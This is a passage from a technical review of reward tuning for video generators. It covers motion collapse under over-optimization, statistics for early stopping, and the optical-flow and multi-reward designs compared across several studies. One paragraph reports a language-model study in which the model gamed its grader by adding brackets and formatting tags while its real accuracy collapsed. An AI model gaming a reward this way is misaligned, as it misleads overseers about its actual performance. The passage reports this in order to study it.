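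The benefit of updating the reward networks became clearer with longer training. With fixed networks, the overall VBench score fell from 84.76 at epoch 7 to 81.90 at epoch 9, while with updates it stayed between 84.6 and 84.8.

Updating the reward model is not always enough. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) tuned Wan2.1-1.3B with a reward model that scores noisy latents directly. With a fixed reward model and a supervised anchor, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 updates, while the dynamic degree fell from 68.06 to 27.78. The published tables give conflicting values for the dynamic degree at the halfway point, 54.17 in one place and about 67 or 68 in others, so it is unclear when most of the fall occurred.

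When Su and colleagues retrained the reward model throughout, the dynamic degree rose to 89.67 at update 300, then fell to 77.78 at update 400 and 19.44 at update 750. They attribute the fall to a fixed target score of 0.9. The generated clips' scores stayed near 0.55, so the loss kept pushing the generator at every step. They replaced the fixed target with the score of a dataset video for the same prompt, so the reward stops pushing the generator when its clip scores at least as high. This happened in 44% of the generator's steps.

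Starting from the same checkpoint, training with the fixed target gave a dynamic degree of 56.9, and training with the relative target gave 69.4. Adding a term that pulls the generated clips' features toward those of the dataset videos raised the dynamic degree further. The main results list 86.72 for the finished method, but the appendix lists 81.9 and 84.7 for its two versions. In the main results, subject consistency fell from 96.35 to 92.89.

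Su and colleagues call the dataset videos real, but they are generated clips from VideoDPO's preference pairs. If the preferred videos in the dataset are mostly calm, retraining will keep training any reward model of this kind to score calm videos higher.

### Why the training reward cannot say when to stop

The training reward can rise whether the video generator is improving or over-optimizing, and testing the same reward on new data doesn't show which is happening. In the *SHIFT* run with fixed reward networks, the reward on validation data rose steadily from −5.15 to −2.22, even though the overall VBench score eventually fell.

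The separation between reward and quality is easiest to see where a correct answer exists. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained language models on school mathematics problems, using another language model's grades as the reward. Without regularization, the grades climbed sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to add brackets and formatting tags that misled the grading model. In a run with a larger model, accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% at the end. Video has no equivalent of a correct answer, so developers have to rely on several imperfect checks.

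A reward that levels off is also ambiguous. The generator may have stopped improving, or, as the TaRoS paper describes, the clips in each group may have become too similar for the reward to distinguish. If the reward model keeps changing, its scores at two checkpoints aren't on the same scale.

### Reported practice and missing tests

Researchers often choose a checkpoint after seeing how a run went. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which tunes Wan2.1-1.3B using a vision-language model's answers to questions about each video, evaluates several checkpoints per method on VBench-2.0 and reports each method's best result. One version, with longer explanations in its training answers, scored 54.85 after 2,000 steps, above the untuned model's 52.99, but fell to 51.89 after 3,000. The main version also collapses beyond about 3,000 steps.

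Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score on the same benchmark makes the result look better than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true dynamic degree of 60%, and the developer measures each on 200 independent videos. The highest of the ten measurements will average about 65%. The error is smaller when all checkpoints use the same prompts and starting noise, because their measurements then tend to rise and fall together. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on a fresh set of prompts avoids the problem.

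*EasyTune* (2026), a paper on generating human movement from text, recommends stopping after initial convergence, at a point chosen by performance on a validation set. This is reasonable advice, but we know of no controlled test of early stopping in video tuning. Such a test would fix a stopping rule beforehand and apply it to several runs. People would then compare the chosen checkpoints with the models after a set number of updates, using prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoints. The declines in *SHIFT*, *CoRe* and *Diffusion-DRF* show that an earlier checkpoint can be better, but researchers identified those checkpoints in hindsight.

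Training for a fixed number of updates is a poor substitute for a stopping rule. In *CoRe*, the dynamic degree fell below 0.3 after between 290 and 850 updates, depending only on which layer of the generator supplied the reward model's features.

### A stopping procedure

The following procedure is a proposal based on these results.

1. Before tuning, set aside at least 200 prompts for choosing a checkpoint and a separate set for the final test. Include both action and calm scenes, and keep the starting noise, resolution, guidance scale and sampler the same throughout.
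2. Choose measures that don't serve as rewards. These should cover movement, stability, picture quality and agreement with the prompt. If optical flow is part of the reward, the dynamic degree is no longer independent, and human judgments of movement become more important.
3. Save checkpoints often, including the untuned model. In one *CoRe* run, the dynamic degree fell from 70.83 to 16.67 in 50 updates, so a checkpoint every few hundred updates could miss the best part of a run.
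4. Write down what will trigger a check, what will end the run, and how to choose the checkpoint.
5. Have people compare the best candidates with the untuned model, without knowing which is which. They should judge movement and stability separately and be able to declare a tie.
6. Run the final test once, on the prompts set aside for it.

The rule has to allow for chance. A dynamic degree of p measured on n independent videos has a standard error of:

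√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 60% on 200 videos, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two such measurements has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so a 3-point fall could easily be chance, while a 10-point fall is about twice the standard error and is worth checking. Halving the standard error takes four times as many videos. Several clips from the same prompt add less information than the same number from different prompts, because they tend to resemble one another.

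Using the same prompts and starting noise for both checkpoints usually makes the comparison more precise. The developer can then count the videos that changed category. Suppose 26 of the 200 videos stopped moving and 6 static ones began to move. The net loss is 20 videos, or 10 points, and the standard error of this difference is:

√(26 + 6 − 20²/200)/200 = 0.027

The fall is now more than three and a half times its standard error. Small differences in *CoRe* also need caution, because its dynamic degrees come from only 72 videos. The gap between 56.9 and 69.4 amounts to nine videos, but the drop to 19.44 is far too large to be chance.

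Suppose the developer decides to measure the dynamic degree every 50 updates, continue if it is less than 10 points below the untuned model's, and otherwise pause for a check. An invented run might look like this:

| Updates | Training reward | Dynamic degree | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60% | Start |
| 50 | 0.58 | 61% | Continue |
| 100 | 0.65 | 57% | Continue |
| 150 | 0.71 | 58% | Continue |
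| 200 | 0.77 | 50% | Pause and check |

The check repeats the measurement for the untuned model and the latest checkpoint on 200 new prompts, because frequent measurements produce false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, each checkpoint has about a 2% chance of appearing to fall by 10 points, so the chance of at least one false alarm can reach nearly 20% over ten checkpoints. If a similar fall appears on the new prompts, the run ends and the checkpoint at 150 updates becomes the candidate for human comparison. Selecting by training reward would have picked the checkpoint at 200 updates instead.

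Each checkpoint's movement score is always compared with the untuned model's, because five successive falls of 3 points would look harmless if each checkpoint were compared only with the one before. A 10-point rise also deserves a check, since deformation or camera shake may have caused it. The other measures need their own limits, so that a checkpoint can't pass on movement while its videos flicker or ignore the prompt.

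The human comparison also needs enough different prompts. For *Diffusion-DRF*, sixteen annotators compared the tuned and untuned models on 200 prompts with three starting noises each, giving 9,600 judgments of text alignment. They preferred the tuned model in 29% of cases and the untuned one in 17%, and saw no difference in the rest. The 95% confidence interval for this 12-point lead runs from 5 to 19 points, or about 7 points either way, compared with about 1.3 if all the judgments had been independent. More prompts therefore usually help more than extra opinions about the same videos.

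Early stopping only lets a developer choose among the models that a run produces. If movement falls from the first checkpoints onward while picture quality rises, stopping earlier keeps more movement but gives up some picture quality, so the developer needs to change the rewards or the training data before starting again.

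## Measuring the result: which combinations kept motion and stability

Choi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which reward combinations have kept videos both lively and stable. They tuned Wan2.1-1.3B with three sets of rewards and measured how much the resulting videos moved. Other teams used four or more rewards but mostly evaluated finished systems, so it is hard to tell what each reward contributed.

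### Three sets of rewards on one generator

The runs used RVM, the velocity-matching method described earlier, without an anchor or classifier-free guidance (CFG). In each of 90 rounds, the generator makes eight clips of about 3.5 seconds for each of 32 prompts. All three sets of rewards included VideoAlign's scores for text alignment (TA) and motion quality (MQ):

- **VideoAlign alone** also included VideoAlign's visual-quality score.
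- **VideoAlign and HPSv3** replaced the visual-quality score with HPSv3.
- **VideoAlign, HPSv3 and optical flow** added a direct reward for movement.

| Rewards | Dynamic degree | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, without CFG | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| Untuned, with CFG | 65.28 | 83.10 |
| VideoAlign alone | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign and HPSv3 | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| VideoAlign, HPSv3 and optical flow | 75.00 | 84.13 |

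Every dynamic degree in the table is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests that each one comes from 72 videos. If so, 39 of the untuned generator's videos counted as moving without CFG. That number fell to 2 after tuning on VideoAlign alone and to 4 when HPSv3 was used for visual quality, but it was 54 with the flow reward. Every run included the motion-quality score, so rewarding motion quality was not enough to keep the videos moving.

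VBench's total score mostly hides the loss of motion. The generator tuned with VideoAlign and HPSv3 scored 4.4 points higher than the untuned version without CFG, even though almost all its videos were static. VBench gives dynamic degree half the weight of each other quality dimension, or about 6% of the total (this weighting reproduces the quality scores that Choi and colleagues published). Losing 48.6 points of dynamic degree therefore lowers the total by only 3 points, which gains on other dimensions can easily offset.

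The flow reward raised the dynamic degree from 5.56 to 75.00, which by itself adds 4.3 points to the total. The total rose by only 3.7, so the other 15 dimensions together lowered it by about half a point. The higher total therefore comes from the restored movement and is not a sign that the videos improved in other ways.

The full reward was:

R = 1.5·TA + 1.0·MQ + 0.1·HPSv3 (general) + 0.1·HPSv3 (percentile) + 0.7·flow

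The two HPSv3 terms have the same names as the generic-prompt and caption-based scores in the *LongCat-Video Technical Report*. RVM adds the weighted scores before subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, so each reward's influence depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on its weight.

The flow reward lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 0.7, so it can change the difference between two clips' total scores by at most 0.7. Suppose a nearly still clip leads a lively one by 0.3 on motion quality and by 1 point on each HPSv3 score, with equal text alignment. Its weighted lead is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the still clip has a flow reward of 0.1 and the lively clip has 0.9, the lively clip gains 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and scores slightly higher overall. If the still clip led by 0.5 on motion quality instead, its weighted lead would be 0.7 and it would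 score higher.

The comparison covers only one flow weight, so it does not show how sensitive the result is to that weight. A flow reward does not always work this well. In the GraftOOD experiments, adding one to HPSv3 reduced the loss of movement but did not prevent it.

### How the optical-flow reward works

The flow reward examines eight pairs of neighboring frames, spread evenly over a clip of 53 frames. RAFT, a network that estimates optical flow, measures how far each pixel moves between the two frames of a pair. The reward uses only the fastest 5% of pixels:

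R_flow = [min(m₁/τ, 1) + … + min(m₈/τ, 1)] / 8

τ = 6·min(H, W)/256

Here mₖ is the average speed of those pixels in pair k, in pixels per frame, and H and W are the height and width of the video. At 480 × 832 pixels, τ is 11.25. At 15 frames per second, a pixel moving sideways at that speed crosses about a fifth of the picture's width each second. If the fastest pixels average 9 pixels per frame in four pairs and 2.25 in the other four, the reward is (4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2)/8 = 0.5.

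Choosing the fastest 5% lets a small moving object earn the full reward. The limit of 1 removes any incentive to move faster than τ, but it doesn't penalize excessive speed. A camera that shakes by 12 pixels per frame also earns the full reward.

For SkyReels, the image-to-video generator, Choi and colleagues changed the formula in two ways. They subtracted the median speed of all pixels in each pair and made the reward fall again at high speeds:

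m = average over the eight pairs of (mₖ − median speed in pair k)

R_flow = clip((m − 3)/2)·clip((8 − m)/3)

The function clip limits each factor to between 0 and 1. The reward is 0 up to m = 3, rises to 0.5 at m = 4 and 1 at m = 5, then falls to 0.5 at m = 6.5 and 0 at m = 8.

Subtracting the median removes most of the credit for camera shake. If the camera moves every pixel by 10, the fastest pixels and the median pixel both have a speed of 10, so m is 0 and the clip gets no reward. At SkyReels' training resolution, the original formula would give this clip the full reward. But a small patch of warping texture can still score well, because the median stays near zero when most of the picture isn't moving.

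Neither formula accounts for the prompt. For a prompt about a calm lake, the clip with more movement still gets the higher flow reward, and the capped version gives no reward to a sprint whose motion exceeds its upper limit. Choi and colleagues used the original formula on Wan2.1-1.3B and the capped one on SkyReels, so their results do not show which works better on the same generator.

### What happened to stability

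For Wan2.1-1.3B, Choi and colleagues published separate stability scores for the full set of rewards, but not for the two sets without optical flow. Readers can therefore compare the generator tuned on the full set with the untuned one, but cannot measure how the flow reward affected stability.

| Measure | Untuned, without CFG | Untuned, with CFG | RVM with all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 91.78 | 95.02 | 98.31 |
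| Background consistency | 95.14 | 97.72 | 96.22 |
| Flicker score (higher is steadier) | 98.95 | 99.54 | 97.25 |
| Smoothness | 98.48 | 98.27 | 98.44 |

Subject consistency improved most clearly, probably because the subject kept its appearance better than before. A frozen clip would also score well on this measure, but most of the tuned generator's videos moved, so freezing cannot explain the gain. Image quality also improved, from 54.75 without CFG to 72.02.

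The flicker score fell from 98.95 to 97.25, which matters more than it may appear. Under VBench's formula, the average pixel difference between consecutive frames grew from 2.7 to 7.0 brightness levels. For the untuned generator with CFG, the difference was 1.2.

Some of this increase may come from movement, which also changes pixels. But the untuned generator with CFG had a dynamic degree of 65.28 and the best flicker score in the table, so a generator can produce a lot of movement without scoring this low. Either fast movement in a small part of the picture or shimmering detail on an otherwise consistent subject could explain all the tuned generator's scores. The frames printed in the paper are 13 frames apart, which is too far apart to show flicker.

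The stability results are mixed. Compared with the untuned generator using CFG, subject consistency improved, smoothness barely changed, and the scores for background consistency and flicker got worse.

### How much the dynamic degree proves

VBench's dynamic degree is a weak test of this flow reward because the two measure almost the same thing. Both average the largest 5% of the flow values and compare the result with a threshold. The main difference is that VBench classifies each video as static or moving, while the reward gives partial credit for slower movement. A high dynamic degree after this training mostly confirms that the generator learned to score well on the reward.

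This objection does not apply to the runs without the flow reward, because nothing in them rewarded optical flow. Their fall to 2.78 and 5.56 is therefore independent evidence that the other rewards favored still videos. The ablation is stronger evidence for this bias than for the flow reward's ability to correct it.

The threshold can also exaggerate a change. Suppose the fastest pixels in 20 of 72 clips move at 10 pixels per frame and the threshold is 11. Speeding up those clips by 15% would raise the dynamic degree by 28 points, although a viewer might hardly notice. Conversely, a generator could halve the speed of its fastest clips without changing its score, as long as they stayed above the threshold.

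A higher motion score is not necessarily better, because camera shake or warping can raise it, and the measure ignores whether the prompt called for movement. There is no published target for the share of these videos that should move, so it is unclear whether 65% or 75% is better.

The small number of videos adds uncertainty. The table uses the standard error from the previous section and treats the videos as independent.

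| Comparison with the full set of rewards (75.00) | Difference in points | Standard error | Difference in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign and HPSv3 | 69.4 | 5.8 | 50 |
| Untuned, without CFG | 20.8 | 7.8 | 15 |
| Untuned, with CFG | 9.7 | 7.6 | 7 |

The flow reward's effect is far too large to be due to chance. The gain over the untuned generator without CFG is also probably real, but the gain over the version with CFG is only 1.3 standard errors. The two runs without a flow reward differ by only two videos, which is too few to show whether HPSv3 preserves more movement than VideoAlign's visual-quality score. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, which could be considerable.

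Small samples also limit other comparisons on this generator. Choi and colleagues report dynamic degrees of 58.33 for DanceGRPO and 57.67 for TaRoS, the method with changing weights, both from runs with CFG and a different sampler. The untuned generator scored 65.28, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

VBench's human-action score, which measures whether people in the videos perform the action in the prompt, is a partial check on the added movement. It rose from 79 without CFG to 95 after tuning, close to the untuned generator's 96 with CFG, so the added movement did not make actions harder to recognize. But DiffusionNFT also reached 95 with a dynamic degree of only 63.89, so this score does not show that the extra movement was useful.

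Human judgments of movement and stability would provide better evidence, but Choi and colleagues relied on reward models and benchmarks.

### The same rewards under three algorithms

The choice of rewards does not alone determine the results. In the earlier SkyReels comparison, RVM, RAM and DiffusionNFT performed differently even though all three runs used the same reward mixture, with the capped flow reward. The table adds their stability scores.

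| Method | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Flicker score | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, without CFG | 64.63 | 86.17 | 96.22 | 97.85 |
| DiffusionNFT | 47.56 | 94.96 | 97.44 | 98.53 |
| RAM | 51.22 | 95.29 | 97.28 | 98.47 |
| RVM | 72.36 | 93.27 | 96.24 | 97.94 |

These dynamic degrees are multiples of 1/246, so they probably come from 246 videos. RVM's lead of 21 points over RAM is about five standard errors, while the difference between RAM and DiffusionNFT is less than one. Anchors are one of several differences between the algorithms, so the cause of the lost movement is unclear.

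RVM's result on SkyReels is the best evidence in these experiments that tuning can preserve both movement and stability. Subject consistency rose by 7 points, and the flicker and smoothness scores did not fall. The dynamic degree rose by 7.7 points, or 1.9 standard errors, which is stronger evidence that movement did not decrease than that it increased. The capped reward subtracts the median speed, so it differs more from VBench's measure than the original reward does.

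RAM and DiffusionNFT scored slightly higher than RVM on all three stability measures, as expected, because their videos move less. Someone who looked only at stability would choose one of them and lose movement. RAM also had a higher VBench total than RVM, 86.61 compared with 86.27.

Results at a higher resolution were less favorable. At 544 × 960 pixels, Choi and colleagues halved the weight of motion quality and put the rewards on a common scale before adding them. The dynamic degree after tuning was 49.19, compared with 54.10 for the untuned generator without CFG and 38.62 with it. The tuned generator therefore scored about 5 points lower than the untuned one without CFG and almost 11 points higher than the untuned one with it. The small drop could be chance, but the rewards did not clearly increase movement beyond what the generator could already produce.

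### One reward or several in LongCat-Video

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* shows example videos that become more static when the generator is tuned with HPSv3 alone than with several rewards. These examples support the result from Wan2.1-1.3B, and they come from a generator about ten times as large, tuned with a different algorithm. But they do not show how often videos became static, and the report gives no motion scores for this comparison.

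The two sets of results also conflict on whether VideoAlign's motion-quality score helps preserve movement. The LongCat-Video developers credit their motion-quality reward, which comes from VideoAlign, with counteracting the tendency toward still videos. Choi and colleagues used the VideoAlign score too, but almost all movement disappeared until they added optical flow.

Several differences could explain this, including LongCat-Video's retrained grayscale motion scorer, its separate normalization of each reward and its KL penalty. No experiment tests them separately, so the published VideoAlign model may not protect movement even though a modified version appeared to do so in LongCat-Video.

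LongCat-Video's human evaluation suits this problem well because its guidelines list both prolonged stillness and excessive jitter as motion faults. Motion quality also includes smooth and physically reasonable movement. In text-to-video comparisons, people preferred LongCat-Video's motion to that of Wan2.2, a larger relative of Wan2.1. In image-to-video, its motion rating was 3.59 out of 5, the lowest of four systems, and Hailuo-02 had the highest at 3.80.

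These ratings compare complete systems with different data and architectures, so they do not isolate the effect of the rewards. The reward tuning used only text-to-video prompts, though the developers report that its benefits carried over to the other tasks. The image-to-video result is still a reason to measure image-to-video clips directly if they need to be lively.

### Systems with four and six rewards

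Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, describe several training stages, including GRPO with rewards for video aesthetics, image aesthetics, motion quality and text alignment. They observe that emphasizing one can harm another. For example, a strong reward for text alignment may make the picture less natural. They call careful balancing crucial but do not publish the weights or compare different balances.

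In Xue and colleagues' human evaluation, judges rated the tuned model's video in each pair as better, the same or worse. The reinforcement-learning stage improved the overall result by 31%. The researchers report large gains in visual and motion quality and a modest gain in text alignment, and they attribute the modest gain to an inaccurate alignment scorer.

The 31% figure is hard to interpret. If it means the win rate minus the loss rate, it could be 45% wins and 14% losses, or 60% and 29%. The number of comparisons is also missing. The evaluation defines motion quality as coherence, smoothness and plausibility, so a video with less movement could still win on motion. It is also unclear which rewards were used, because the description of the experiments lists text–image alignment in place of motion quality. The framework's overall result is encouraging, but it provides no evidence that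 this set of rewards preserves the amount of movement.

A system with six rewards deals with stillness more explicitly. In Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence*, the generator is LingBot-Video, intended for robotics as well as general video. Its rewards cover:

- **Visual quality:** HPSv3 scores for the frames.
- **Text alignment:** answers to questions about whether each described action happens at the right time.
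- **Dynamic degree:** a vision-language model's grade for the amount of movement.
- **Motion coherence:** whether movement unfolds at a natural speed instead of in slow motion.
- **Human motion:** the absence of deformed hands, extra limbs and similar faults.
- **Physical plausibility:** whether objects behave realistically and the described task is completed.

For the dynamic-degree reward, the vision-language model grades movement from 1 to 5, and the system converts the grade to a value between 0 and 1, so a 4 would become 0.75. VBench's measure of the same name uses optical flow instead. Ideally, the vision-language model would recognize that a shaking camera adds no meaningful action, but it could make mistakes, so its grades would need checking against human judgments.

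The reward for natural speed addresses motion that is present but too slow. A generator trained to reduce visible errors can slow a movement down without stopping it. A clip of a person taking three seconds to lift a cup may still satisfy the text-alignment reward, but the speed reward would penalize it.

A frozen clip would lose points on several of these rewards because it would get a low grade for movement, fail questions about actions, and leave the task unfinished. It may still score higher on visual quality and human motion, since a motionless hand is easier to render correctly. Normalizing each reward within its group keeps those two from dominating just because their scores vary more. This is a sensible design for keeping both movement and stability, although Ma and colleagues use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model at this stage.

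The evidence for LingBot-Video includes example videos from before and after post-training. The later videos are more stable and physically realistic, with fewer deformed hands, less distortion of robot arms, and fewer objects that pass through each other or appear twice. But post-training also included a stage that used real videos as preferred examples and generated ones as rejected examples, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The improvements could come from either stage, and the examples do not measure how much the videos move.

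### Rewards applied to the noise

*NoisEasier* (Pu and Kong, 2026) leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts the random noise for each video. It uses generators that need only four sampling steps, so it is practical to send the reward's gradient back through the whole process. After 25 rounds of adjustment, the noise should lead to a video with a higher reward.

The rewards combine two image scorers, a video–text scorer and a motion reward. Pu and Kong added the motion reward because the others tended to favor static content. It treats the amount and steadiness of movement separately:

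R_motion = tanh(M) + λ·[1 − tanh(C)]

M measures the optical flow that remains after subtracting each frame's average flow, which removes uniform camera movement. C measures how much the flow changes from one pair of frames to the next. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off toward 1, increasing an already large value adds little. The weight λ determines how much steadiness counts. M and C need to be averages over pixels, because sums over the whole picture would push tanh close to 1 for almost any moving clip.

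The table gives invented examples with λ = 0.5.

| Clip | M | C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Steady movement of a subject | 1 | 0.3 | 1.12 |
| Shaking camera | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Jittering texture | 1 | 2 | 0.78 |

This formula handles camera shake better than RVM's original flow reward, which can give a shaking clip the maximum score. It still rewards some defects, since the jittering texture scores higher than the frozen clip. It can also penalize natural movements that change direction quickly, such as those of a runner's legs.

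Pu and Kong tested three generators on VBench. "T2V-Turbo (MS)" and "T2V-Turbo (VC2)" are faster versions of the generators ModelScope and VideoCrafter2.

| Generator | Dynamic degree | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateLCM | 29.17 → 30.56 | 98.19 → 98.57 |
| T2V-Turbo (MS) | 70.83 → 71.39 | 95.51 → 95.29 |
| T2V-Turbo (VC2) | 51.67 → 59.17 | 96.29 → 96.10 |

The dynamic degrees are multiples of 1/360, which is consistent with five videos for each of 72 prompts. If that is the sample, the gains for AnimateLCM and T2V-Turbo (MS) amount to five and two videos, too few to distinguish from chance. The gain for T2V-Turbo (VC2) amounts to 27 videos, which would be about two standard errors if the videos were independent, but videos from the same prompt are not.

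All three generators therefore kept their movement while following the prompt more closely, and smoothness changed by less than half a point. The scores compare videos before and after applying all the rewards together, so they do not isolate the effect of the motion reward. They also come from only 25 adjustments to the noise for each video. Hundreds of updates to a generator's weights create many more opportunities to over-optimize the same reward.

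### Comparing the combinations

The RVM experiments include an ablation with motion scores, and LongCat-Video illustrates its ablation with examples. The four-reward framework and LingBot-Video mainly provide recipes, with results for one or more whole training stages. NoisEasier measures results before and after applying a complete set of rewards. McSc kept VideoCrafter2's movement by reweighting preference pairs instead of using an explicit motion reward.

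| Combination | Evidence | Effect on motion | Effect on stability | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign alone (RVM, Wan2.1-1.3B) | Ablation | Dynamic degree fell from 54.17 to 2.78 | No separate scores | Only one generator |
| VideoAlign and HPSv3 (RVM, Wan2.1-1.3B) | Ablation | Fell from 54.17 to 5.56 | No separate scores | Only one generator |
| VideoAlign, HPSv3 and optical flow (RVM, Wan2.1-1.3B) | Ablation | Rose from 54.17 to 75.00 | Subject consistency rose, but the flicker score fell | The reward nearly copies the test |
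| VideoAlign, HPSv3 and capped flow (SkyReels) | Same rewards under three algorithms | 72.36 with RVM, 51.22 with RAM and 47.56 with DiffusionNFT, from 64.63 | Maintained or improved with all three | The outcome depends on the algorithm |
| Two HPSv3 rewards, motion quality and text alignment (LongCat-Video) | Example videos from single- and multi-reward runs | Less static than with HPSv3 alone | Not measured separately | No motion scores for the comparison |
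| Four rewards for aesthetics, motion and alignment | Recipe and human preference for the whole stage | Judges preferred the motion, but its amount is unknown | Included in the motion judgment | Weights and contributions unknown |
| Six rewards, including graded movement and natural speed (LingBot-Video) | Recipe and before-and-after examples | Not measured by the examples | Fewer deformations and physical errors | A stage using real videos may explain the gains |
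| Image, video–text and motion rewards (NoisEasier) | Before-and-after scores on three generators | Rose by 0.56 to 7.50 points | Smoothness changed by less than 0.4 points | Adjusts noise instead of training the generator |
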